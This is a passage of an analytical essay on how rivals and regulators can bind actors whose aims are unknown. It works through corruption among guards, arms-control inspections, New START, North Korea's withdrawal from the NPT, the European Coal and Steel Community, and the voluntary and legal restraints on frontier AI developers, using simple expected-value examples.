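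The circle fails if all three guards agree to steal the treasure. If it is worth 90 and they share it equally, each gets 30, so the owner can break up the plot by promising more than 30 to any guard who reports the others. With nine guards, each share would be 10, and a reward slightly above 10 would be enough. But the money has to come from someone outside the circle who wants to keep the treasure safe, and the guards have to believe this person will pay.

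Hurwicz gives an example in which the chain of guards ended with people who gained more from exposing corruption than from joining it. Members of a government agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials then ran a sting and prosecuted the corrupt members. Hurwicz thinks they probably acted out of self-interest, since the case helped their careers and protected them from blame.

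He concludes only that corruption is not inevitable, based on what he calls "casual empiricism". Some rules may be unenforceable because too few people support them, and he suggests Prohibition in the United States as a possible example. Relying on intervenors also brings back the problem of judging intentions, because someone has to recognise which judges and officials are honest. This can still be an improvement, since a country may know far more about its senior judges' records than about a foreign government's aims.

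### Where trust is safer

Moving trust to a new party is easier to justify if that party would gain little by abusing it. That gain includes any bribe the bound party would pay. B gains 2 from betrayal, so it would pay up to 2 for a false report. That is enough to bribe an inspector who expects to lose 1 by lying. If three such inspectors must all approve the report, the bribes would cost more than 3, and B does better to comply. The bribe that someone might offer rises with the stakes of the agreement, so a salary that keeps a building inspector honest may be too low for an arms treaty inspector.

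But a guardian with nothing to gain may also fail to act, as in Rwanda. It needs a reason to do its job that does not also tempt it to exploit the people it protects. The officials in Hurwicz's sting had such a reason, because they benefited from convictions and would have lost their careers if they had joined the scheme.

Rivals should be able to check what the guardian does. Iraq could not tell who listened to the recordings, although it could count the inspectors who entered its buildings. Both sides would have less reason to be suspicious if a monitoring system gave them identical copies of everything it collected, but some of that material might be secret.

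It also matters whether the parties can replace a guardian that fails, and how quickly. Crypto AG's customers could have bought from another firm as soon as they learned the truth, but Lebanon could not dismiss the Syrian army. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM, but Iraq went without inspections for almost four years. Makers of advanced AI chips would be especially hard to replace because there are few of them.

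The people who enforce an agreement, verify it and supply its equipment should not all fail for the same reason. In Iraq, the United States lent inspectors, flew the aircraft, judged the results and led the enforcement. If Iraq doubted American motives, it had reason to doubt every part of the system. An agreement on AI chips could have the same weakness if American firms designed the devices, American servers checked their locations and the American government decided on penalties. China would have to trust one government for all three jobs. To avoid this, Chinese engineers could check the devices, and a body that neither country controlled could run the servers. They might be no more honest than their American counterparts, but a change of policy in Washington would no longer affect all three jobs at once.

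## Are AI developers bound by rules, or only by their own promises?

The companies that develop the most advanced AI models write many of their own rules and often check their own compliance. By December 2026, the restraints on them ranged from company policies to European law. The table applies the compliance condition to the main restraints. It also shows who can cancel each rule, because a penalty won't deter someone who can repeal the rule before breaking it.

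| Restraint | Who could detect a breach | What a breach costs | Who can cancel the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | Staff, and outsiders who review its procedures about once a year | Reputation | Anthropic's board |
| A voluntary pause | The company, and any outsiders it admits | Reputation | The company |
| The White House accord | Staff, and an outside auditor | Reputation | Each company, for itself |
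| Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | The evaluators | Bad publicity | Anthropic |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Fines and limits on sales | EU lawmakers |

### A promise that its author can rewrite

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training temporarily if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 but did not lower any safeguards already in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

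Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains narrower promises. In one, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. That lead may be short, since StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

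The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve. This is a form of divided control, but the trust can't veto changes to the policy itself, because the board only has to consult the trust before making them.

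Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Anthropic (2026) discloses that it finished one round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy, issued in 2024, extended the interval to six months. Its reason, that rushed tests are worse tests, is sensible, but a deadline cannot bind a company that is free to extend it.

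Anthropic sets out its more ambitious aims in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. The company also grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, reports that the company met a goal for testing its safeguards almost three months early.

### The case for flexibility

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite adds that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

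Suppose the leading developer is careful and creates a 5% risk of catastrophe. A pause would cut that risk to 2%, but a careless rival that took the lead would create a 15% risk. The pause then reduces the total risk only if the chance that such a rival takes the lead is below about 23%.

This is a reasonable argument, but outsiders can accept it only if they believe the developer is more careful than its rivals. They must also trust its estimate of how fast those rivals are moving, which it has a commercial reason to exaggerate. Every developer can make the same argument, so they might all keep going even if they would all prefer a joint pause. Similarly, two groups of citizens may each submit to a king because each doubts the other will resist.

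The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. In the essay's view, Anthropic will now do what it thinks is right, and others must decide how far to trust its judgement. Comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong suggest that less changed than this implies, because a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. The comments add that such policies were meant to turn into regulation, which by then looked very unlikely.

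### A joint pledge and six evaluators

A pledge by all the leading companies could answer the objection to acting alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that each company is to have its own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

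The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", imposes no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It also specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its word. If a company broke its word, the other signatories could do little except complain or stop complying themselves.

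Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders look for problems. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. By mid-October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and those with the least access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

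Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that METR cannot normally see the design of the models, because its staff may also work with other companies. The same conflict between transparency and security limits arms inspections.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). A more important difference is that bank examiners report to a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR, which Anthropic chose, can only publish what it finds.

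Publicity may still be enough to prevent ordinary corner-cutting. Suppose a company would gain 5 from a breach and lose 20 if it were exposed. The breach stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 25%, so evaluators who raise that chance from 10% to 40% make it unprofitable. But if the breach would gain the company 50 by helping it win a race, the company would come out ahead even if exposure were certain. Evaluators without an enforcer are therefore least effective when the temptation is greatest.

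### What law adds

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose AI models and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it expected a 50% chance of that fine, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than €750 million to it. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which could cost the developer far more. Developers cannot cancel these rules themselves, but they can lobby lawmakers to do so.

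American law is weaker and less settled. In June 2026, the federal government set up a review of models before their release, but participation is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but Congress could override that requirement before it takes effect.

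California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Such a law turns a company's promises into duties, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

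Courts can also make developers pay for the harm they cause, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though the public would gain. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough.

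By late 2026, Anthropic was itself asking for binding rules. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. This power would fill the largest gap in the table, because an outsider could stop a dangerous project before it caused harm.

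Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the essay but thinks a domestic slowdown would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A longer slowdown would need an international agreement, which might depend on the chip-based checks described earlier.

### What does a voluntary pause reveal?

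Companies sometimes delay or withhold models when no law requires it. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

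Such a pause is evidence of a company's aims only if a less scrupulous company would not have paused. Suppose a delay costs $10 million and brings benefits worth $4 million in reputation, recruitment and lower legal risk. A company will then delay only if it values the added safety at $6 million or more. If the benefits are worth $12 million, even a company that cares nothing about safety will delay. OpenAI's decision is hard to interpret because a model that fails safety tests might also harm customers and lead to lawsuits, which would give any company a reason to delay.

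Outsiders don't know what Anthropic gave up by delaying or what it gained. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. If the model would not have been ready in November anyway, Anthropic gave up little. Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to resume, and it may extend the delay beyond January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

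The company's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and they rose by 7% or 8% on the day of the announcement. A major share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded the delay.

The prospectus for the share sale is better evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties, so the company had a reason to describe its plans accurately, though liability did not oblige it to keep to them. Liability also gives companies an incentive to disclose risks, whatever their motives.

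Some of Anthropic's other measures are better evidence of its intentions than others. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which takes them away from other work and would be hard to fake because so many people would know. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. The clusters may make the public safer, but they also protect trade secrets, so a purely commercial company might build them too.

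Amodei hopes to make good conduct more rewarding. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", job candidates and sometimes customers favour companies with responsible practices, and competitors then copy those practices. If this works, careful and careless companies will increasingly behave alike. This pooling may make AI safer, but it leaves outsiders less able to tell which companies would remain careful if the rewards disappeared.

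Calvin and Amodei interpret the same company's record differently. Calvin points to actions including deals for $500 billion of computing capacity and the end of the company's unilateral commitment to pause. Amodei responded by citing costly decisions, including the delayed release of the Mythos model and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks that circumstances the public could not see forced some of them.

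Anthropic's position on legislation may be more revealing, because it concerns the company's willingness to be bound. A leaked draft bill that it had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the bill would also have made it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The draft may have been a compromise that Anthropic thought Congress would pass, and the essay may reflect a real change of mind. But a company risks little by endorsing strict rules that it expects to fail, so the amendments Anthropic seeks once a bill is close to passing will be better evidence than either document.

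## When does binding settle the problem, and when does it only postpone it?

Binding an actor settles the problem of its unknown aims if the binding lasts as long as the actor could do the harm it is meant to prevent. If it ends sooner, others still have to judge those aims, and the actor may be stronger by then. Treaties and laws can lapse, and a company can keep a promise for years and then cancel it once keeping it becomes expensive.

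### Five tests

Five questions help to predict whether a mechanism will last long enough:

- Does it cover every seriously harmful act? If it doesn't, the actor may switch to one it leaves out, as some players did in the experiments of Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues.
- Does it survive growth in the actor's power? A penalty of 4 that follows half of all breaches deters an actor that would gain 2, but not one that would gain 3. Limits on compute weaken in a similar way as dangerous AI models become cheaper to train.
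- Will the enforcers still want to enforce it? They may lose interest, come to need the actor's help, or find the actor too dangerous to punish.
- Can others see a breach before the harm is irreversible?
- Is breakout time longer than response time? Response time is how long others need, once they notice a breach, to stop it or make it harmless.

Detecting a breach before it is complete doesn't help if others respond too slowly. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a bomb, and other states need six months to agree on a response and carry it out. If inspectors notice the work after three months, the others finish with three months to spare. If inspectors notice after eight months, the bomb is still four months away, but the response comes two months too late. A state that leaves the agreement openly gives the others the full 12 months.

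Speed matters less if others can punish the actor afterwards and it can't escape, but this restrains only an actor that fears punishment.

### How long must a guarantee last?

In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, A keeps the peace only if B's guarantee of 0.25 has at least a two-thirds chance of surviving into the second period, because A gets only 0.1 if the guarantee lapses. B could reassure a more doubtful A by guaranteeing a larger share, but B would then gain more by breaking the guarantee.

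| Share that B guarantees | Chance of survival that A requires | What B gains by breaking the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 0.30 |

With a guarantee of 0.40, A can accept a one-in-three chance of survival. But the expected penalty needed to make B keep its word is twice as large as with a guarantee of 0.25.

The second period may also be a long way off. If a guarantee has a 2% chance of lapsing each year, its chance of survival stays above two-thirds for about 20 years. At 4% a year, it stays above two-thirds for just under ten years, and at 10%, for less than four. A guarantee that looks solid in any single year can therefore be too weak to prevent a war today over something that will happen in 15 years.

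### A treaty with an expiry date

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2026. Each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Under its formal title, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, it had a term of ten years that could be extended by at most five. Either side could leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, and no outside body could overrule that decision.

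The two sides exchanged data twice a year and inspected each other's bases. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the inspected side declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year, so a false declaration always risked exposure.

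Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) reports that he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

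Satellites can still count missiles and bombers, but without data and inspections it is harder to tell how many warheads the missiles carry, as the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, pointed out. The State Department was highly confident that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024. It thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year, but did not consider this a threat to American security. So the United States could probably detect the most serious breaches even without inspectors.

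Breakout could be quick because both countries keep warheads in storage and many of their missiles can carry more than they do now. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how far the United States could expand its deployed forces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which favours adding warheads, gives the time needed to add them to land-based missiles.

| American weapons | Warheads or bombs it could add | Time needed |
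|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500, realistically | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Three to four years |

Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds of weapons to its bombers. The Russian and American arsenals could both nearly double, although the Federation of American Scientists thinks expansion on that scale is highly unlikely. Loading more weapons onto bombers, the fastest step, would not have broken the New START treaty, which counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it carried.

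Both sides could tolerate such a short breakout time because the treaty was not their only restraint. An extra 500 warheads would not let a state destroy submarines it cannot find, so its rival could still retaliate. Each side could also load its bombers about as quickly as the other. If New START had been the only protection against nuclear attack, it would have failed the fifth test.

### How the limits lost their supporters

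New START had clearer weaknesses in its coverage and enforcement. It left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of its newest ones, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile. It also did not bind China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020.

Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that when the military balance shifts against one party to an agreement, that party becomes interested in cheating or leaving. He thinks this may explain why Russia violated the earlier INF Treaty. For New START, much of the shift came from outside the agreement. A limit that suited two roughly equal powers looked worse to American officials once they expected to have to deter a third power too. The second test therefore has to cover growth in rivals' power as well as the actor's own.

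Each side could enforce New START mainly by threatening to drop its own limits. That threat works as long as the other side values those limits. A government that already wants more warheads loses little if the treaty ends, and by 2025 some influential Americans did want more.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

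Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen that November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that there were still no negotiations on new limits.

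### A breach in plain sight

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, and its inspection agreement took effect in April 1992, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The agency's inspectors soon found discrepancies that suggested North Korea had undeclared plutonium, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German foundation, recounts. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors.

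In October 2002, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. According to the Acronym Institute, North Korea neither confirmed nor denied this. The fuel shipments stopped. If the accusation was correct, inspectors had been watching one route while North Korea explored another, and the freeze had failed the first test.

North Korea's next steps were hardly secret. Between 22 and 24 December, it cut the inspectors' seals and disrupted their surveillance equipment at its reactor and reprocessing plant. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that the inspectors left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003, North Korea declared that it was leaving the treaty immediately, although the treaty requires three months' notice.

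North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries probably had much less time than that to respond, because once North Korea had separated the plutonium and moved it, they could no longer be sure that an attack would destroy it. But they still had months of warning, far more than inspectors could have hoped for if North Korea had cheated in secret.

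The agreement failed mainly on the third test. A long breakout time helps only if someone is willing to respond, and the states that could have responded had reasons not to. A military attack could have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. China, North Korea's main trading partner, had reason to fear its neighbour's collapse, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. The International Peace Institute (2010) records that the Security Council condemned the nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009 and imposed sanctions, but by then North Korea already had the weapons that the sanctions were supposed to deny it.

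The right to withdraw made matters worse, because a state could acquire reactors and expertise as a member and then leave with both. The inspectors' seals could show that someone had reopened a plant but could not prevent it.

The freeze did not prevent a North Korean bomb, but the delay permanently reduced the country's nuclear capacity. North Korea had been building two much larger reactors when the freeze began. They deteriorated during eight years of neglect, and North Korea never finished them. The country may now have about 60 nuclear warheads, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate reported by DW. With the larger reactors, it could probably have had many more, and sooner.

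### An agreement that outlived its purpose

The European Coal and Steel Community also had an expiry date, but its expiry caused no alarm. On 9 May 1950, five years after the Second World War, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the 50-year founding treaty in 1951.

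The claim that war would be materially impossible was too strong. Coal and steel were essential for making weapons, but the mines and mills stayed on national territory, where a determined government could have seized them. The Community's High Authority could demand information from firms and fine them, but it had no police or troops. When it asked for emergency powers in 1959 to deal with a glut of coal, the member governments refused. The Authority could have done little to stop a German government set on war.

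It did better on the second test, because the same rules bound France and Germany and both gained from them. Earlier controls had applied only to Germany. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the German army after the First World War, but the Allied inspectors left in 1927. When Hitler openly rebuilt the army in 1935 and sent it into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, France and Britain did not stop him. After the Second World War, the Allies set up an authority to divide the coal and steel of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, between German use and export. A recovering Germany would have had good reason to escape such control.

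The European Coal and Steel Community replaced the International Authority for the Ruhr. West Germany gained equal status and a large market, and French steelmakers gained more secure access to German coal. West Germany therefore had more to lose by leaving as its industry grew, whereas a binding mechanism usually weakens as the bound actor becomes more powerful.

French suspicion faded slowly. In August 1954, the French parliament rejected a plan for a European army that would have included German soldiers. West Germany still joined NATO the following year and began to rearm. When the Coal and Steel Community expired in July 2002, the European Union took over its work, and hardly anyone thought the risk of a Franco-German war had risen.

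This is weak evidence that the Community itself made the peace. Allied troops were stationed in West Germany, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and Germany had become a democracy. Any of these might have prevented a war without a coal and steel treaty. But the troops could respond quickly to a breach, so the Community didn't have to pass all five tests alone, and it had decades to change what the two countries wanted.

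### What delay can buy

Suppose that A can bind B for ten years, after which B will be free, and that A loses 5 by doing so. If B were free today, there would be a 40% chance of it betraying A. A would lose 50 if that happened, so its expected loss is 20. A could also protect itself completely at a loss of 25, but this isn't worthwhile while A doesn't know B's aims. The value of binding B depends on what happens during the ten years.

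| What changes in ten years | A's expected loss once B is free |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| A builds defences that cut its loss from betrayal to 20 | 8 |
| B's interests change, and the chance of betrayal falls to 15% | 7.5 |
| A learns B's aims and pays for protection only if B is hostile | 10 |
| B grows stronger, and betrayal would cost A 60 | 24 |

Even if nothing changes, A has had ten safe years, which may be worth more than 5. If B grows stronger, A's prospects after the ten years are worse than before. Delay therefore helps most when A uses the time better than B does.

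The United States and Russia made little use of the five years they gained by extending New START in 2021. Their talks on future arms control began that year but ended in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nothing replaced the treaty, and each side knew less about the other's warheads when the extension ended than when it began.

Some Americans, including some who wanted a larger arsenal, still wanted the extra year of limits that Putin offered. The Congressional Research Service summarizes arguments that the United States could keep preparing to add warheads during that year, and that Russia could build up faster if the limits ended. A delay can give the slower side a military advantage as well as a chance to negotiate.

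Learning is the easiest of these benefits to lose, because full enforcement hides B's aims for as long as it lasts. North Korea's state news agency blamed the country's withdrawal on American hostility and called the International Atomic Energy Agency a tool of the United States (KCNA, 2003). That explanation may have been sincere or a pretext. The eight-year freeze did little to show which, because a government that wanted security and one that was waiting for a better moment to build a bomb could both have kept the reactor closed while the fuel oil arrived.

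Russia's conduct after 2023 is a little more revealing. Russia apparently stayed close to the warhead limit for nearly three years without inspections, when it could have hidden a modest increase. But a much larger increase would probably have been visible and might have led the United States to respond in kind, and Russia also had an expensive war to fight. Its restraint is some evidence that it did not want a large nuclear build-up at the time, but we can infer little from it about what Russia would do with more money and less fear of an American response.

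### Is all security only postponement?

One could object that every mechanism in this section only postpones the problem, because constitutions fall, treaties expire, locks wear out and enforcers lose interest. The distinction between settling a problem and postponing it may then seem meaningless.

But many dangers don't last forever. A builder's bond only has to hold until the roof is finished and has survived a few winters. A deposit on a house is needed only until the sale goes through. In these cases binding settles the problem completely, even though it is temporary, because the opportunity for betrayal ends before the binding does.

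The objection is stronger when the danger has no natural end. If a mechanism has a 4% chance of lapsing every year, its chance of lasting a century is less than 2%. But if the risk starts at 4% a year and halves every decade, the chance that the mechanism never lapses is about 44%. Repeated postponements can therefore produce lasting safety if each one makes the next failure sufficiently less likely.

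France and West Germany may have followed roughly this course, as more firms and officials came to depend on cooperation. Perkovich argues that restraint in arms control can likewise improve political relations as well as depend on them. New START is a discouraging example, since US-Russian relations collapsed while it was in force.

For nuclear weapons, the objection is largely right. Nobody can make people forget how to build them, and a new leader may want what the previous one renounced. Governments therefore need to replace each agreement before it ends. The United States and Russia knew from the beginning that New START could not run beyond early 2026. They could have agreed to keep its limits in force until a new treaty was ready, but the side that benefited more from the old limits would then have had a reason to stall.
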